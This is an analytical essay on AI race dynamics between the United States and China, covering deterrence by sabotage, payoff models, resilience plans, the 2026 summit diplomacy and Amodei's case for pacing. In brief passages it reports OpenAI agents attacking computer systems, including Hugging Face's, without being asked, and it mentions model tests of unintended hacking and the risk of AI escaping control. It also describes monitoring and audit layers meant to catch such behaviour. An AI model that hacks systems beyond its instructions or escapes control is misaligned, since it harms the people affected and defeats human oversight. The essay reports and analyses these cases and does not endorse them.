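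The leader might instead hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could, because rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of deterrence by sabotage acknowledge. Both can be right, because a satellite can show a rival that a data centre exists but not whether the AI inside has begun to design its successor. A rival that can't see this progress might attack years too early or wait until it is too late.

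Better security may also make an attack more likely. A rival whose spies can steal the leader's work can keep up, so the leader gains little by racing. If security keeps the spies out, the rival may conclude that only force will stop the project.

Finally, a rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race. That requires a very close race, which lowers the risk of war but raises the risk of losing control of the superintelligence, because neither side has a lead that would let it slow down to work on safety.

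A smaller advantage from reaching superintelligence first weakens the trap and much of the reason to race. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the gap in capabilities matters, not who crosses a threshold a week earlier, so China would be unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's. James Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, concludes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the prize justifies neither intensive arms racing nor pre-emptive attacks.

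In the same volume, however, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' expectations about AGI affect stability more than the true rate of progress. A country could start a war to prevent an advantage its rival was never going to have. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that make such attacks more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the answer in a later version of their study as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Mueller therefore advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that AI companies want to impress investors and get more attention than the government.

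### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of attack could create stability. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. If every power expects this response, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

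Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the threat of sabotage to work because no state could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and even an ally would have reason to fear that the developer would lose control. States also have the means to interfere, they argue, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a few blockages in the chip supply chain could delay a project for months or years. A developer could protect itself only by spending time and money it needed for the race.

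They also propose that the trigger for an attack be an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. Ordinary AI development, including research in which AI helps people, would not provoke an attack.

A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts first to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon. They argue that MAIM therefore does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, or proof of who carried out the sabotage. A developer that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to start them, even if it never learns who was responsible.

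### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr wrote an early critique, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates its main objections. The threat of a crippling attack is hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The threat also gives each country a reason to hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could block the attack.

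The first objection is strong against a threat to destroy an entire industry but weaker against a threat to delay one project. A saboteur that could corrupt a training run or stop deliveries of a crucial part would not need to hit hundreds of targets. But it would have to keep sabotaging the project, and the victim would repair the weakness each time.

The American think tank CNAS suggests that if China were about to reach AGI first, the United States should consider striking the data centres that train and run it. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during an existing conflict, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would bomb China or the United States to prevent a future threat.

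Even a believable threat of sabotage may fail to deter. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a country loses its project whether it gives the project up or saboteurs destroy it. It may as well try. A winner-take-all prize gives rivals the strongest reason to threaten sabotage, but it also makes the leader hardest to deter. Suppose a country loses 5 if sabotage stops its bid for superintelligence and gains 100 if the bid succeeds. The bid is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 95%. If success is worth only 10, a 67% chance is enough to deter the country.

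Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. Threats aimed at an intelligence recursion could push a developer towards slower and safer methods. Minor sabotage would show the developer that its rivals were serious, and it would have less money for research if it had to spend more on protection. If the developer pressed on, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence, but it supports a more modest policy than deterring every attempt to build superintelligence.

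The critics' other main worry is timing. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may misread them. Even good intelligence could cause many false alarms. For example, analysts might flag 90% of real bids for dominance but also 10% of harmless projects. If one project in 20 is a real bid, about two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

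Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke a response, to begin with mild forms of sabotage, and to let each other inspect their projects. They also don't think a threat needs an exact trigger. The United States has not said precisely how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has tested the threshold. But everyone would notice an attack like that, whereas an intelligence recursion could begin inside a data centre without any change visible from outside.

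How much this matters depends on how long a recursion would take. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. They also argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that support nuclear deterrence. This second criticism applies only in part, because MAIM relies on preventing success, not on punishing an attack. But the victim of sabotage might retaliate anyway, possibly against the wrong country if it could not tell who was responsible.

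Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes another kind of trigger in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A coalition of states would agree on safety and security standards, and would threaten force only as a last resort against someone who broke them and created a clear and imminent danger. A government could then know in advance how to avoid an attack, whereas under MAIM without an agreement it would have to guess which advances its rivals would tolerate.

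### Making an attack pointless

Mazarr rejects the idea that peace between nuclear powers rested on threats to strike first. In his account it rested on the opposite. Each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by starting a war. MAIM turns this around by making pre-emption a permanent policy. He proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, with four parts:

- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and show restraint in how they use new capabilities.
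- Each invests in intelligence about the other's progress, and about accidents and misuse.
- The United States keeps up in AI, so that it never becomes desperate.
- Governments make computer networks, infrastructure and public services much harder to disrupt.

Mazarr thinks the last part is the most important. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer either country total dominance. The danger would then come mostly from smaller emergencies, such as an engineered disease or an AI that escapes control. Bombing another country's data centres would not solve those problems.

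The proposal depends heavily on this forecast. Promises not to attack are easy to keep while neither side fears defeat. If an intelligence explosion gave one country a sudden lead, its rival would have to choose between keeping its promise and protecting its independence. Mazarr concedes that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared, but he thinks leaders would probably see that progress was gradual and that attacking was impractical.

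*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a related plan, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. If the United States could ride out whatever its rival did, the rival would gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less reason to panic if the rival pulled ahead. In the payoff model, the strategy raises L, the value of coming second, and unlike a promise to share the prize, it would not need the winner's consent. It is uncertain whether the strategy could raise L enough against a superintelligence, because nobody knows what the defences would have to withstand.

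MAIM and the two resilience plans give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, because a heavily protected project might be a bid for dominance. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want to make data centres hard to attack. Mueller writes that a country cannot make itself as safe as possible and also reassure its rivals by staying exposed. The better policy depends on what each side fears more. Protection calms both sides if they mostly fear an attack, but if they mostly fear a rival's victory, each will see the other's protection as preparation to win.

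Mueller also explains why small attacks are harder to deter than large ones. A government has to consider the risk of nuclear war before bombing American or Chinese data centres, but not before bribing an engineer. If an attack takes very few resources, it may be worth trying even with a small chance of success, and if nobody can trace it, threats of retaliation won't deter it. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return may not work either, since a country that is losing the race would gladly lose its own weaker project if the leader's were destroyed too. A winner-take-all prize therefore leads more readily to covert sabotage than to open war, although an attack that begins in secret can escalate.

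### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the contest between the United States and China as a sequence of games. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither sabotages the other, and that sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 6 and raises the saboteur's by 2. A country that sabotages alone gets 12 and leaves its rival with 4. Sabotage adds 2 to a country's payoff whatever the other does, so both choose it and each ends up with 6 instead of 10.

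Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, one at a time. Each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play makes restraint easier by letting each side punish the other for accelerating. Punishment works only if the contest lasts long enough for it to be carried out, so a country that expects a wonder weapon to end the contest has less reason to worry about it.

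The last game adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the invented example, suppose each country's sabotage also adds to a shared danger, perhaps by driving projects into hiding. If the danger added by one country's sabotage harms each country by more than 2, sabotage no longer benefits the country that carries it out, whatever the rival does.

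But shared danger could also be a reason for sabotage. If a rival's project is reckless, disabling it might make both countries safer, which is part of the case for MAIM. The danger can encourage cooperation only if both countries think their hostility adds to it.

Nonproliferation is also a narrower goal than a pause. The United States and China could agree to keep tools for making biological weapons away from terrorists while competing in everything else. Fearon thinks they may have a common interest in doing so, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that AI would be harder to control because the same tools have enormous peaceful uses.

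### Could faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time may be the wait for AGI. A government that can't tell how advanced its rival is, or what the rival intends, will tend to assume the worst and arm itself. The rival then does the same. Kreps compares this to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker transition would shorten this uncertainty, provided rivals could follow each other's progress through test results, computing power and other visible signs.

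Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because it could simulate a blockade or a round of sanctions and show leaders how the other side might react. If rival governments used similar simulations, they might form similar expectations and be less likely to go to war by mistake. Kreps acknowledges that governments could trust a flawed forecast too much, and that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress when its rival did not.

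Brundage takes the opposite view, arguing that companies already cut corners on safety because of competition, and that faster progress would leave less time to set standards and check that developers follow them.

Whether a shorter wait for AGI is safer depends on how much racing raises the annual risk of war. Suppose that risk is 3% a year until AGI arrives. The total risk is then 46% over 20 years and 26% over ten. But if a faster race doubles the annual risk to 6%, the total over ten years is also 46%.

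Openness has a similar limit. Visible progress can calm a rival by correcting exaggerated fears if AGI is a useful tool that many countries will have. But if the first country to get it will dominate the rest, the others can judge from that progress how long they have left to attack. Kreps's case for openness is therefore much stronger when second place is tolerable, and she says governments should treat AGI as shared infrastructure and not as a secret weapon for whoever gets it first.

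### The same attack with two different prizes

A worked example shows how much the loser's payoff matters. Suppose a lagging country has a 10% chance of winning the race. Attacking the leader's data centres would raise that to 30%, but retaliation and lost trade would reduce the attacker's payoff by 5. The attack would also carry a 10% risk of a major war, worth −100 to each side. Winning is worth 20. Losing is worth −80 if it means subordination and 5 if it means a smaller share of the benefits. For simplicity, assume the AI itself never causes a catastrophe.

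| The laggard's expected payoff | Losing means subordination | Losing means a smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not attack | −70 | 6.5 |
| It attacks, with no risk of a major war | −55 | 4.5 |
| It attacks, with a 10% risk of a major war | −60 | −6.5 |

A country that faces subordination gains 10 by attacking, even with the risk of war, and would still attack if that risk were anything below 30%. A country that would instead get a smaller share loses 13 by attacking. It would lose even with no risk of war, because an extra 20% chance of winning is worth only 3 to it and the attack itself lowers its payoff by 5.

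Minor sabotage can still be worthwhile. If a cyberattack raised the laggard's chances by the same amount but reduced its payoff by only 1, the country that expected a smaller share would gain 2 overall, as long as there was no risk of war. The attack would stop being worthwhile once that risk reached about 1.8%. A milder prize can therefore remove the motive for an attack that brings the attacker heavy losses, but leave a motive for spying and minor sabotage.

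The leader also has a stake in the laggard's payoff. Suppose the leader has the same values as the laggard, fears subordination if it loses, and would also suffer a loss of 5 from the attack. Its project has an expected payoff of 10 if the laggard holds back and −24 if the laggard attacks, compared with 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A leader that expected an attack would do better not to race, unless it could persuade the laggard that losing would not mean subordination. Persuading the laggard would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0 to 10.

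## Which picture of the payoff do governments act on?

A government acts on the payoff it expects, even if it is wrong. Officials' statements are one guide to what it expects, but officials also speak to win votes, budgets and negotiations. Actions are better evidence when they require a sacrifice. A government that expected finishing second to be ruinous would not sell its rival the chips needed to catch up, and one that expected a race to end in catastrophe would accept some delay to prevent that.

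### What American officials say

The Trump administration usually describes AI as a contest with one winner. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan compares this contest to the space race, and the Soviet Union remained independent after losing that race.

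In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much larger prize. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later Trump wrote on social media that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

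The plan and Bessent's remarks imply very different values for L, the loser's payoff. A country that comes second in setting standards loses money and influence, but L may still be positive. If nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, L is close to the value of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, lowering L that far raised the highest risk of extinction worth accepting from 12.5% to 83%. Few officials would defend an 83% risk of extinction, which suggests that some of this language is rhetoric.

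About a week after his "day after tomorrow" remark, Bessent also said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

### What the United States has done

Trump's record on regulation fits the language of a race. On his first day back in office, he revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote in spring 2026 that winning the race required clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" put up by state legislatures and politicians in Washington.

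The administration added some oversight later that year, but made most of it voluntary. An order reported in June directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where companies could help find and fix software vulnerabilities. In August the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

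The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it alongside Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
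- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed tests in which models did something similar.

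The accord creates no legal duties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

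A government would be unlikely to ask for outside audits of the risk of losing control if it saw no such risk, and leaving those audits to the companies would be a large gamble if it put the risk above 10%. But the administration may think that companies will protect themselves without a law, or it may dislike regulation whatever the risk, so the accord is a poor guide to its estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe.

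Recent decisions on export controls are harder to reconcile with the idea that the winner takes everything. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and that summer it allowed sales again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. Supporters argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That strategy is reasonable in a long contest for market share, but if the race were short and coming second were ruinous, a quarter of the revenue would not make up for helping a rival.

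On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

| American action | If second place means ruin | If a race could ruin everyone |
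|---|---|---|
| Removing rules on developers | Expected | Surprising |
| Selling H20 and H200 chips to China | Surprising | Surprising, unless it is part of a deal on safety |
| Tightening chip controls in November 2026 | Expected | Possible, as a way to gain time |
| Voluntary audits | Possible, because they impose no speed limit | Expected, but far too little |

Neither picture explains everything governments have done. The American government behaves most like one that expects a large commercial and military prize, worries about accidents, and doesn't expect the contest to end soon. Its policy may also lack a single logic. Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, voiced different views on chips, though Bessent later played down the difference by saying that everyone was following the president's instructions.

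### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese official documents put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and warned of unprecedented risks. That August the government's "AI Plus" guideline called for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, targets a country could meet without leading frontier AI development.

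Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. The founder of DeepSeek has said the company's aim is AGI, and the chief executive of Alibaba said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. State media also welcome a Chinese lead. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua celebrating DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had left the United States following.

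China's chip purchases are more informative. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would want every foreign chip it could get, so if China is turning them down in favour of a domestic industry, it seems to expect a longer contest. But Chinese developers may have rented chips abroad instead, and Bessent had a political interest in showing that the sales had done little harm.

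This evidence fits Kahl's forecast of a split lead, with China ahead in physical industry. It does not show that China would stay out of a race to superintelligence. The engineers, power stations and data centres that support wide adoption could also support an attempt to get there first, and a secret programme would not appear in a public plan. CNAS also accepts that China could reach AGI first.

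The distinction matters for American policy because racing against a rival that is not racing adds danger for little gain. The United States might also start the race it feared if Chinese leaders saw it approaching superintelligence and decided that adoption was no longer enough.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. AI became a more prominent subject in the autumn. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, and China did not immediately say whether it would accept, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

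Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a channel to communicate about incidents. Despite the name, the talks cover all kinds of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

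The American position was less clear a week later. On 2 October, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), whose headline contrasted his stance with the progress at the summit. The next day, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reported that Washington was still preparing that proposal.

Bessent said in a speech in New York in November that the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents, but that neither had committed to slow down AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

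Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, given by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named energy, farm products and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. But he told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

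In an interview the day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both sides read the new understanding as Bessent does, it covers many more weapons. It does not cover AI research. Bessent also said in the interview that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

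These measures would make sense under either picture of the payoff. Even rivals gain from knowing that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI and not from an enemy. Sharing test methods may lower p without slowing anyone down. But neither government could learn from an incident channel whether the other was secretly racing, so the channel would provide little of the assurance that a pause needs.

Neither government has slowed down, but mistrust could explain that even if both take catastrophe seriously. In the example from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* with L at −1, a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 40% would still race if it thought its rival was less than 17% likely to pause. Such a government would have strong reasons to develop inspection methods and to test whether its rival was willing to use them. The dialogue has not publicly reached that stage, which is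 better evidence that the governments think the danger is low than the lack of a pause is.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei argues both that democracies must not lose the race and that they must slow down. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September he put more weight on care, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

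The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

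Pacing here means slowing progress without halting it. Amodei thinks democracies should slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he explains that a Chinese lead would bring "grave danger" because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and because China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks.

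That passage contains both pictures of the payoff. If the rival's AI fails, everyone suffers, and if it works, the loser falls under the winner's power. In the notation used earlier, D is large and L is strongly negative. The passage also assumes that the rival's AI is riskier than one's own, which in Tan's model gives a country an extra reason to lead. Chinese developers could believe the same about American companies, and the incidents of 2026 would give them some evidence for it.

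The limit on slowing down conflicts with the time Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's example, a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause, so the first two steps could provide about a year but would use up the whole lead. Any longer delay depends on the third step, an agreement with China, which Amodei considers the hardest to verify.

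In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

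In the second essay, Amodei also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. This is a fair criticism of models that hold p constant, but careful work takes time. A developer that needs five years to reduce p to almost nothing, but has only one year before a rival reaches superintelligence, still has to decide whether to gamble.

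### The critics

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a Chinese lead would become domination. Like Kahl, he notes that a lead in one area of AI may not bring a lead in others. A country with a leading model still needs minerals, energy and engineers to produce drones. In payoff terms, he doubts that L is as low as Amodei assumes. To test this, he asks whether an advantage works outside the laboratory, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next release.

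He also warns that a large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that describes how China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the same danger. Slowing down by the length of the lead would reduce this danger by letting China come closer, but the United States would have no spare time left.

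His objection that Amodei contradicts himself is weaker. He accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control, then assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. But the passage he quotes considers both possibilities, and a leader can reasonably fear both a rival's success and its failure if each has some chance of happening.

Leavy criticizes the plan from the opposite side, as a gift to China. That would be a strong objection to an American pause of unlimited length. It is less convincing against a plan that ties the slowdown to the size of the lead, although nobody can measure the lead exactly, and overestimating it would let China take first place.

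In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's pace could protect the leader's position, but it would also remove the pressure that makes rivals cut corners, so a self-interested proposal could still be a good one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, which is some evidence that competitors did not see the proposal only as a trick, although they give up nothing by approving of a rule that does not yet exist.

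### Playing out the race

Researchers can also watch how people behave when they play governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams representing states and AI companies choose what to research, negotiate with each other and take some actions in secret, while facilitators decide how uncertain actions turn out.

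Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Teams often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because the theft of a technology could erase a lead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of a game. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes generally required cooperation between teams that had strong incentives to compete.

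The findings come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison. The designers also decided in advance which technologies exist and how dangerous they are, so the number of disasters in the game isn't evidence of how often they would happen in reality. Players have only a few hours to learn their roles, and nobody dies if they start a war. A better test of the two pictures would run the same scenario many times, telling some players that second place means subordination and others that it means a smaller share of the benefits. If the first group raced and sabotaged more, that would show how the perceived prize affects behavior.

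The sessions show that people given a competitive role will often seek an agreement without being told to, and that reaching one is usually easier than making it robust. As of 2026, governments have reached an agreement on incident reporting but have not yet tried to make an agreement on speed robust.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Liu and Widder compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on reduced-specification Nvidia chips made for sale in China under American export controls. American officials took the chips as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took them as evidence that the "technology blockade" had failed and that China should rely on itself. Users of the American forum Reddit talked about Nvidia's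 share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

R1 also needed far less computing power than people had assumed its American rivals used. American officials argued for building data centres faster, although R1's efficiency could have been a reason to build fewer. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which then serve as proof that the race is real.

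Their study shows that each government fitted the same event into a story it already believed. It can't show how much less either would have spent without that story, and it covers only one company's models. They go too far in concluding that commentary about the race does not describe an existing fact, because companies in both countries compete for customers and computing power, and would do so even if no politician mentioned a race.

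A speech that only changes expectations makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma model, but it can decide the result in the stag hunt model. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of catastrophe and L at −1, a country should pause if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will too. Chinese leaders who thought the United States had a 50% chance of pausing would therefore pause. If an American speech about the need to win lowered their estimate to 40%, racing would become the better choice, even though the technology and the danger had not changed.

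Talk can have the same effect by changing how bad defeat seems. If hostile statements convinced the Chinese leaders that losing would be worth −3 instead of −1, they would need to be 62% confident, and 50% would no longer be enough. American officials who say that nothing else would matter if China won may therefore lead China to draw the same conclusion about an American victory. Reassurance could have the opposite effect, but it is less believable because a country planning to race would also want its rival to relax.

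### Public opinion

American voters seem to want both a lead in AI and more caution. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, about four in five adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. About as many wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

People object more strongly when asked about superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was provably safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. These answers show caution, but not how likely people think a catastrophe is, and many may have had no settled opinion before the survey.

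People in China are more optimistic than Americans about AI in general. In an international Ipsos survey published in 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But a person can welcome a better translation app and still fear superintelligence, so the gap is weak evidence about how either public would regard a pause.

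Public fear also puts only limited pressure on a government that expects defeat to be ruinous. In its survey, Gallup asked people whether they would accept slower development, but not whether they would accept it if China took the lead as a result. A government that believed the winner would take everything would see those as very different questions.
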